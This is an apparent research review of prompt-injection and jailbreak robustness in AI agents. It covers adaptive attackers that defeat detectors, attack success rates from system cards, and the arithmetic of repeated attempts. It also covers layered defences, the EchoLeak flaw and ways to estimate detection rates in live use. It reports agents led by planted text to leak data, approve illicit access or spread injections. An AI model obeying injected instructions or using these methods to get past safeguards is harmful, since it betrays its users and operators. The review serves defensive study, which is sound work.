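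In another small experiment, attack success fell from 57 to 31 percent when the defender could remember earlier rounds. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new session, so operators might benefit from linking a user's attempts across sessions.

The benchmark also helps explain why old attacks are a poor test of a new model. Successful sequences of messages, replayed unchanged, worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12 percent against the other two models.

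Average rates can also hide a weakness that an attacker could target. In a follow-up on one scenario, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another scenario, with a forged claim of authority, Gemini failed 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. The defenders in this benchmark had no tools and no separate detector, so the rates describe the models' own resistance. Attackers' success was still rising at round 15, the cutoff the team chose to limit computing costs.

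### Is such an attacker realistic?

Few real attackers have the access that Nasr and colleagues allowed. A service does not have to reveal its detector's confidence score, and it can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. Someone who plants an injection in a web page may never see how the agent responded.

Attackers are at a disadvantage when they cannot develop their attacks on the target or a close copy of it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, but attacks developed by querying GPT-5 directly sometimes did.

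A detector can also be useful even if it only forces attackers to make more attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 46. Some attackers would give up before then, and an alert operator might notice the failed attempts.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could beat it in a day. They also concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", so they are useful as part of a larger defence.

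This concession is consistent with both views. Whether 46 attempts are enough to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker could gain and whether anyone is watching. An attacker who automates the attempts can make the extra 33 with very little effort.

Schulhoff, one of the paper's main contributors, takes a harder line in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, arguing that guardrails do not work, partly because there are far too many possible prompts for a vendor to test. A random sample can describe a very large population, so the number of prompts is not a problem in itself. But attackers do not choose prompts at random, so a vendor's claim to catch 99 percent of attacks describes only the attacks in its sample.

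Ma and colleagues call the twelve-defence test a valuable stress test but object that people helped to produce many of its attacks, so others cannot easily repeat it. They also describe its attacker as having full access to the model, although only the test of RPO used the model's weights. Their own benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a much weaker attacker. It does not know which defence it faces, sees no detector scores, and learns only how often its planted text succeeded. It has six rounds in which to improve the text. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

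| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4 percent of the time. PIGuard cut that rate by nearly half, which is worthwhile but far from its perfect score against the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks against PIGuard succeeded only 4.6 percent of the time. The success rate against PIGuard also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, it was 17.3 percent when the user specified the whole task and 54.2 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever an outside document asked. In the second case, an injection can look like ordinary content, so a detector has little to recognise.

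AI tools are also making attacks easier to adapt. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, reports that AI coding assistants could read the code of three defences (Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT) and produce attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent.

### Defences that have held up so far

In AutoDojo's tests, defences that limit an agent's actions resisted attacks best. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions. CaMeL, which controls how outside data can influence the agent's actions, was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL and similar designs out of their test because, in most of their scenarios, an agent using such a design settles its plan before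 it reads any outside text, so the attacks could not have succeeded.

*ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that checks where the details of an action came from, and reports that adapting the attack to this defence had a negligible effect. The attack was AutoDojo, which has the same lead author as ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) is a small independent test of Progent. On a weak open model, Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The team warns that its single handwritten attack may have been weak. Under attack, the agent completed about 26 percent of its tasks with Progent and 45 percent without it.

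A narrow check in ordinary software can also hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Preventing the disclosure of particular secrets is much easier than recognising every harmful answer, so this result does not carry over to detectors in general. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which have that broader job, have also faced extensive adaptive testing by people.)

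Better training has also produced some low attack success rates. He and colleagues trained models on many kinds of injections, then attacked them with an automated search that made up to 248 attempts on each of 40 tasks.

| Model | Defence | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 17.5% | 2.5% |
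| Qwen3.6 27B | SecOPD | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PIPETTE | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The team tested its own method, PIPETTE, against attacks written by a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the search had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. These limits matter because attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5 percent of the time in this evaluation, but 96 percent of the time when Nasr and colleagues attacked a larger version with a much stronger model. PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attacker of that strength.

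Some adaptive tests fail to produce a usable attack. *RAISED* (2026), another training method, ran a published attack program against its models, but in most configurations the program never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red attack the finished model in scenarios left out of training, and fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards that surround the model in a product. That rate is per attempt, so a persistent attacker would be more likely to succeed. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may also have made this test easier for GPT-5.6. On other sets of attacks and tasks that the team had held back, the model's average resistance ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent.

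In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested different attackers against the same model, Gemini 4 Argon. In each of 100 scenarios, a group of cooperating agents tried to make Argon take an unrelated but harmless action, with the safeguards outside the model turned off. When the agents ran on weaker Gemini models, they succeeded in at most about 1 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. When they ran on Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 percent within 150 attempts and 34 percent within 320. Argon may have been easier to manipulate because the goals were harmless. Even so, attacks reused from an earlier human contest succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, so testing with those alone would have missed most of this weakness.

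## How often do injections succeed against current AI agents and products?

With each major model, AI companies publish a system card that reports how the model performed in safety tests. For models that work as agents, these tests now include injections in web pages, emails and code. In most of the 2026 tests described below, a single injection succeeds against the newest models less than 5 percent of the time. Attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts.

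These rates apply to a model together with whatever safeguards the tester left on. They do not measure what share of real attacks a company's detectors catch in daily use. Outsiders cannot calculate that share, and the companies may not know it either.

### Results in the system cards

OpenAI attacks its own models with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that it also uses in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model in September, resisted 99.79 percent of the indirect attacks and 99.99 percent of the direct ones, which come from the user.

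OpenAI covered two cheaper models in a separate October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Press reports put Sol's resistance at 97.13 percent for indirect attacks and 99.99 percent for direct ones. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on the card, gives both figures, while Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, takes the indirect one from a blog's analysis of the card. The indirect figure is at least consistent with the September card, since it falls between the scores of the older GPT-5.6 Sol (96.23 percent) and Astra.

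Differences between such high scores are easier to see as failure rates:

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | about 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.01% |

(The direct figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).)

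If OpenAI kept the test the same between cards, Astra fails on indirect attacks about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol fails only about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both columns come from GPT-Red, but they measure different abilities. The direct test requires a model to rank instructions by who sent them. In the indirect test, the attacker's text is mixed with material the agent needs for its task, which probably makes it harder to ignore.

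OpenAI trained its models against GPT-Red, so a test with GPT-Red may understate how vulnerable they are. OpenAI also tested with 1,810 attacks from public contests in attacking AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan held in early 2026. The attacks aimed to steal data, destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

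The same card reports another relevant test, which OpenAI lists under alignment. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Among runs in which the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised instructions in 52 percent, GPT-6 Sol in 11 percent and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are not typical. Results depend heavily on the test, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

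Anthropic reports separate results for different kinds of agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result from a small sample. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might encounter, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

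For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, draws its figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41 percent, against 2.09 percent for the older Opus 4.8. (Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, to which Anthropic adds stronger safeguards against cyber and biological misuse for the Fable version.)

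Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Gray Swan on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark of 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that model's attack success rate on the benchmark as 0.1 percent after one attempt and still near zero after 100. For Opus 4.6, it reports about 18 percent after one attempt.

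The clearest figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon are still those of Kurakin and colleagues. With outside safeguards turned off, their attacking agents succeeded in about a third of scenarios within 320 attempts.

Resistance to injections has improved quickly. In an email test that SecurityWeek describes, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. A review of Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* card reports further improvement against indirect injection. The rates above may not apply to the newest models, which include those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, both from November 2026.

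### Why many attempts succeed where one fails

The Opus 4.6 figures at the start of this section come from VentureBeat's account of the model's card. The agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on. Without safeguards, the attacks' success rate rose from 17.8 percent on one attempt to 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

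Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 17.8 percent, this gives 86 percent after 10 attempts and practically 100 percent after 200. The measured rate was more than 20 points lower, which suggests that the scenarios were not equally vulnerable. If *pₛ* is the chance of success in scenario *s*, the average over *N* scenarios is:

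average success within *k* attempts = (1/*N*) Σ [ 1 − (1 − *pₛ*)ᵏ ]

Ten invented scenarios come close to the measured pattern:

| Number of scenarios | Success on one attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 3% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **17.8%** | **36%** | **80%** |

Most of the rise comes from the six scenarios in which a single attempt nearly always fails. A tester who tried each scenario once would probably record most of them as safe.

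A single-attempt rate therefore gives only a rough idea of how often a persistent attacker could succeed. GPT-6 Sol failed on 2.87 percent of indirect attacks. If each query counts as one attempt and the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, the success rate within 100 attempts could range from 2.87 percent, if attacks always succeed in the same few scenarios and never in the rest, to 95 percent, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. For Astra, the same calculation gives a range of 0.21 to 19 percent. An attacker who learns from each reply, like those in the adaptive tests, could exceed the upper limit.

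An attacker can spread repeated attempts across many accounts. Sending the same email to 200 employees of a company amounts to 200 attempts if each employee has an assistant that reads their inbox. These attempts may be less varied than those in a laboratory, because the attacker has to write the text in advance and may never see a reply. But one success may be enough to get the data the attacker wants.

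### Why the percentages do not rank the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, each with 15 attempts per scenario. This makes a league table tempting:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
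| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Comparing one company's models with each other is reasonable if the company ran them on the same attacks. Comparing models across the two companies also requires the same selection of attacks, the same reasoning settings and equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's figures come from a curated set of attacks from two rounds of contests, and its Astra figure is for a version with safeguards on. Gray Swan adds attacks as it holds new contests, so the benchmark's name can refer to different sets of attacks in different cards.

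The way testers collect attacks can also favour one company's models. In an extreme example, OpenAI had attacking models write jailbreak prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, then ran the prompts on old and new ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the prompts in the high-risk biology set, while the newer Astra refused 97.3 percent. OpenAI explains that the older models were bound to do badly on prompts aimed at them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing. A model from another company might also do well on these prompts because nobody had designed them to defeat it.

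Companies also differ in what they count as a success. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the injected text must extract sensitive information from a user's conversation. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so the same text has to work on many conversations. Google considers this harder than getting a model to misbehave in some unspecified way. The agents that attacked Gemini 4 Argon only had to make it take an unrelated, harmless action. The same model could therefore have a low attack success rate on the first test and a high one on the second.

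The kind of agent can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but that injections eventually succeeded in most scenarios in the graphical interface. If a company published only the coding result, readers could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Even results from the same company can be hard to compare over time. Injections had a success rate of zero against Opus 4.6 in that coding test, and 2.09 percent against the newer Opus 4.8 in the coding test that Digital Applied summarises. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the increase.

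Readers also need to know whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, if each attempt independently had a 0.41 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56 percent of scenarios. If 0.41 percent were instead the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the attacker would succeed in about one scenario in 240.

Companies choose which comparison to emphasise. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview at resisting attacks on agents, and highlighted its record low rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections and that Anthropic reported this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Both descriptions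 can be accurate, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between the other two models on coding and computer-use tests. The Simula researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and do not regard the problem as specific to Anthropic.

A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. An evaluator could keep the attacker, tools, task and number of attempts the same and change only the model, then keep the model and switch the safeguards on and off. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models. An attacker who adapts to each model complicates the comparison by sending different models different text, but the evaluator can still give each attacker the same starting information and budget.

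### Research set-ups and real applications

The tests in system cards use environments that the company or its contractors built. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 37 real applications built on language models. It combined 185 injected tasks (things an attacker might want done) with 21 ways of wording the attack, for a total of 143,745 queries in eight settings. That total equals 37 × 185 × 21, which suggests that the study tried each combination once. If so, it provides little evidence about persistent attackers, who would probably succeed more often.

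Real applications proved more vulnerable than the set-ups researchers usually test. Several differences could explain this. A typical research set-up gives the model one narrow task, such as summarising a review, so an instruction to do something else stands out. A real application may have long instructions, many functions and users who ask it to do whatever a document requests. In Ma and colleagues' test of PIGuard, the attacker succeeded about three times as often when the user let an outside document set the task.

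The choice of model may also contribute. Developers who pay for every query have a reason to use a small, cheap model, and small models can be much less resistant. GPT-6 Luna failed on indirect attacks 20 times as often as Astra in OpenAI's tests. Developers may also have spent more effort making an application useful than testing it against attackers.

Cui and colleagues also found that simple attack wordings worked better than complex ones. This is consistent with the success of adaptive attackers, who put a lot of effort into each attack but keep whatever works, which may be a plain sentence. Complicated wording might be too hard for a small model to follow, or easier for a well-trained one to recognise as an attack. A benchmark that contains only elaborate attacks could therefore make an application look safer than it is.

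The team tested defences added to the prompt and defences built into the model, and found that both had limitations in real applications. A company that buys a model with a good system card therefore still has to test its product with its own instructions, tools and data.

### Failures in products

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. According to Cross, an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden text. When Copilot processed the email in the background, the text could make it send confidential data out of the company.

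EchoLeak did not require the employee to click on anything or approve an action. Many safeguards for agents rely on a person noticing something odd, and nobody had a chance to do so here. Security software that watches for suspicious requests might also miss this kind of attack, because the injection arrives as ordinary data through a channel the software treats as harmless.

The software around a model can also have flaws. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, a framework that developers use to connect models to tools. According to Cross, an injection could run unauthorised code by exploiting how the framework turned the model's output into actions. A test of the model's resistance alone would not have found this weakness.

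An entry in a vulnerability catalogue shows that an attack was possible, but not how many people used it before the fix. The evidence about criminals in 2026 is similarly incomplete. Cross discusses the theft of $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance in January, but the thieves had compromised executives' devices and no AI agent was involved. Cross also attributes to IBM an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures the cost of known breaches, not how often criminals try injections or how often detectors stop them.

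In simulated environments, OpenAI's testers found that some injected texts made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into its emails, files and workplace messages, where other agents might read it. Cross cites a report by the security company Adversa AI for this result. The experiment involved no real users, so it is evidence only of what criminals could do. If such an attack worked outside the laboratory, each success would create new attempts, so a low success rate per attempt would offer less protection.

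### Why the detection rate in live use is unknown

A company that runs a detector on real traffic can calculate its precision by having staff review the flagged inputs and separate attacks from false alarms. It cannot calculate the detection rate from the flagged inputs alone, because it would also need to know how many attacks the detector missed, and those are not labelled. A tester can calculate the detection rate because they supplied the attacks and know which inputs they are.

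Companies discover some missed attacks later through their effects, for example when a customer complains about a payment. But data theft may leave no visible damage, and many missed injections fail because the model does not follow them. A company that counts only the misses that led to complaints will overestimate its detection rate.

Attacks that a detector misses are hard to find because attacks are rare. Suppose an email assistant reads a million messages a day, 100 of which contain an injection, and its detector flags 80 of those. The 20 it misses are among the roughly 999,900 messages it passes, or about one in 50,000. Staff who checked a random 10,000 of the passed messages would find 0.2 attacks on average. They would have to read about 500,000 to find ten.

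An audit of 10,000 messages would most likely find nothing, but the company could still be missing as many as 300 attacks a day. It could then conclude only that it detects between 21 percent (80 of 380) and 100 percent of attacks.

People may also disagree about what counts as an injection. A job applicant's hidden request for a good rating clearly does, but the same sentence might appear as an example in an online article about security. An attacker's test message, sent to find out whether the assistant reads hidden text, may contain no harmful instruction. Two companies could report different detection rates for the same traffic because they classified these cases differently.

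Companies have reasons to publish little, since details about missed attacks could help attackers and a low detection rate would be bad publicity. The system cards report tests run before release, and even a careful test may not reflect how the model behaves afterwards. 鲍 reports that OpenAI noted in the October card that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for an injection. A model that treats test material as suspect might be less careful with an ordinary email.

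### How a company could estimate it

The most direct way to estimate a detector's detection rate is to plant known attacks in live traffic. A company could send injections to test accounts that have dummy data and harmless tools, and that its detector cannot distinguish from customers' accounts. If the detector caught 180 of 200 planted attacks, the estimated detection rate would be 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That rate describes only the planted attacks, so its usefulness depends on which attacks the company chooses. Google looks for new kinds of attack through internal and external programmes, according to its description of its Workspace defences. Planting recently discovered attacks would be more informative than reusing old ones.

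Audits can estimate the misses among real attacks if staff concentrate on the messages most likely to contain them. They could divide the passed messages into groups by the detector's score and check a larger share of the high-scoring groups. If group *h* contains *Nₕ* messages and staff find *mₕ* attacks in a random sample of *nₕ*, then:

estimated misses = Σ *Nₕ* × ( *mₕ* / *nₕ* )

estimated detection rate = attacks flagged / (attacks flagged + estimated misses)

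In the email example, staff might check the 10,000 highest-scoring messages that the detector passed and find 15 attacks. If a random sample of the remaining messages contained none, the estimated detection rate would be 80 / 95, or 84 percent. The true rate is 80 percent, because the sample missed five attacks with low scores. This method works well for attacks that the detector nearly caught, but badly for unfamiliar ones, which detectors often give very low scores. A different detector or a capable general-purpose model could choose the messages for review instead, but it would also miss some kinds of attack.

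Two detectors can also provide an estimate without a large audit, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that one detector reads incoming text and another watches the agent's actions. After staff have removed the false alarms, the first has caught 80 attacks, the second 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first detector therefore caught 40 of the 50 attacks that the second one found, or 80 percent. If the detectors make their errors independently, the total number of attacks is about:

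80 × 50 / 40 = 100

Independence is a strong assumption. If both detectors tend to miss the same subtle attacks, the real total is higher than 100 and the first detector's rate is below 80 percent. The first detector also prevents the agent from acting on any injection it blocks, which leaves the second detector nothing to observe. The company would have to replay the blocked messages to a copy of the agent in an isolated environment. Even then, the second detector would catch only injections that affected the agent's behaviour, so the estimate would leave out the ones the agent ignored.

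OpenAI's existing monitor for misaligned behaviour could serve as the second detector. It covers all uses of GPT-6 Astra that involve tools and checks for behaviour such as exceeding the user's authorisation, which an agent under an attacker's control might also do. The monitor was not designed to count injections, so staff would have to trace each alarm to its cause.

Companies that keep old traffic could also search it whenever they learn of a new kind of attack. They might find attacks they missed months earlier and learn how long the method had gone unnoticed. Privacy rules and customer contracts may limit how much traffic a company can keep or let staff read, especially private emails.

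## What detection rate would dependable protection need?

The detection rate a company needs in live use depends largely on how many times an attacker can try. If a detector catches 80 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one past it. To keep that chance to 1 percent over a hundred such attempts, the detector would have to catch about 99.99 percent of attacks. The best systems in BELLS-O caught about 95 percent. An operator can accept a lower rate if a successful attack does little harm, few people attack, or the service cuts attackers off early.

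### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier formula for repeated attacks on agents also applies to detectors. If a detector catches each of *n* attempts with probability *d*, independently of the others:

chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − *d*ⁿ

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
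| 80% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts goes undetected is roughly *n* times the miss rate, as long as that chance is small. An operator who expects ten times as many attempts therefore needs about a tenth of the miss rate to keep the same risk.

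Repeated attacks can still succeed when the model itself resists most of the attempts that the detector misses. If the detector catches 80 percent of attempts and the model resists 90 percent of the rest, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. An attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts would then have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why real attempts are not independent

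Most detectors give the same text the same score every time. So if an attacker sends one known attack ten times to a detector that catches 70 percent of attacks, the chance of getting past it is still 30 percent, far below the 97 percent in the table. Small rewordings may also fail for the same reason as the original.

The formula can also overstate the difficulty of an attack, because an attacker can reuse one reliable bypass. Suppose someone wants answers to 50 forbidden questions and the detector catches 99 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, each answer would take about 100 tries, or about 5,000 in all. If the attacker instead spends 100 tries finding a universal jailbreak that also answers the first question, the other 49 answers take one try each, for a total of 149.

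Many successful attacks do not work every time. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that a prompt that had worked once produced a harmful answer again only about 20 percent of the time. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attacker whose text gets past the detector can gain by sending it again.

### Measured success against number of attempts

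Hughes and colleagues tested an automated attacker that tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 forbidden requests and saw only the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the plain requests when asked once. The attacker succeeded on 41 percent of the requests within 100 variants and 78 percent within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, trying 100 variants of each request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests.

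As in the agent test of Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts, because some requests were much harder than others. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) similarly reports that a few prompt-model pairs accounted for most of the failures, while 81.7 percent of pairs produced none in three samples.

Newer attackers need fewer attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 84 percent of requests within 20 attempts, 93 percent within 50 and 99 percent within 200. The number of attempts also affected which attack looked strongest, as one method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often within 15.

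A tester who can afford only 100 attempts per request might measure each request's success rate and apply the formula above to predict the result of 1,000. Feng and colleagues found that this was wrong by 12 percentage points on average. A request that never succeeds in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, but if its true rate is 0.5 percent, an attacker will almost certainly succeed within 1,000. They obtained an average error of 1.7 points by assuming that success rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution, which gives:

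share of requests that still resist after *N* attempts ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

The tester estimates *C* and α from the first 100 attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that α is constant. In tests on small open models, α rose with the number of attempts, so a forecast with a fixed α would eventually underestimate the attacker's success.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 63 percent of runs of 100 attempts even if the attack never works. The curves from Feng and colleagues may be somewhat too high because they relied on automated graders, whereas people checked the successes that Hughes and colleagues counted. Both sets of curves mainly describe the models'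 own resistance, and adding a separate detector would change them.

### Adding more detectors

An operator could combine several weaker detectors and block anything that any of them flags. If two detectors each caught 70 percent of attacks and their errors were independent, together they would miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) and catch 91 percent. On the same assumption, eight such detectors would catch more than 99.99 percent.

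But detectors often miss the same attacks. Suppose that two detectors both miss the same fifth of attacks, and that each independently catches 87.5 percent of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent on its own (0.8 × 0.875). Together:

joint miss rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125

Together, the two detectors catch only 79 percent. A third detector of the same kind would raise the rate to 79.8 percent, and adding more could never raise it above 80 percent.

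Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two detectors with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same inputs:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and 0.58 in the example with the shared fifth.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations among checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. 5.2 percent got past both judges, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. Combining one of the judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4 percent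 expected with independent errors.

The rules probably helped because they match text patterns and do not depend on a language model's judgment. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, four judges gave about as much protection as 1.65 independent ones.

A detector's own score poorly predicted how much protection it would add. Yang extended the rules so that their miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 percent (again counting referrals as misses), but the judges had already caught nearly all of the newly blocked actions, and the extension stopped nothing that had got past any group of three judges. The rules also missed 52.9 percent of harmful actions in a field they did not cover. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid their patterns, but Yang did not test an adaptive attacker.

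Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model from 2023. The attacker knew which defence it faced and searched for prompts that would defeat it.

| Safeguards | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| All six weaker safeguards | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| Guard model and the other six | 2% |

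Combining the six weaker safeguards helped, but less than separate tests had suggested. In those tests, all six had failed on the same 47 percent of requests. The guard model, a language model trained to detect harmful content, provided nearly all the protection in the full set. Even its result depended on the attacker, because a different automated attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19 percent of the time.

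The full set of safeguards was also unusable because it refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for the model alone. Some were refused only when the safeguards were combined, since 23 of the prompts had passed every safeguard separately.

### Evidence from Gandalf

Layering has worked better against people in an online game. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which players try to get a password out of a model. The researchers work for Lakera, which sells the detector Lakera Guard. In late 2024 they collected about 280,000 prompts from 15,448 players, who played against GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.

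Three levels each had one main defence: a check for certain words, a second model that judged the conversation, or detailed instructions to the model to protect the password. A final level combined all three. Every player who reached it had beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of them beat the combination, depending on the task the model had been given. Some of the others may have stopped playing, so we don't know how many could have succeeded with more time.

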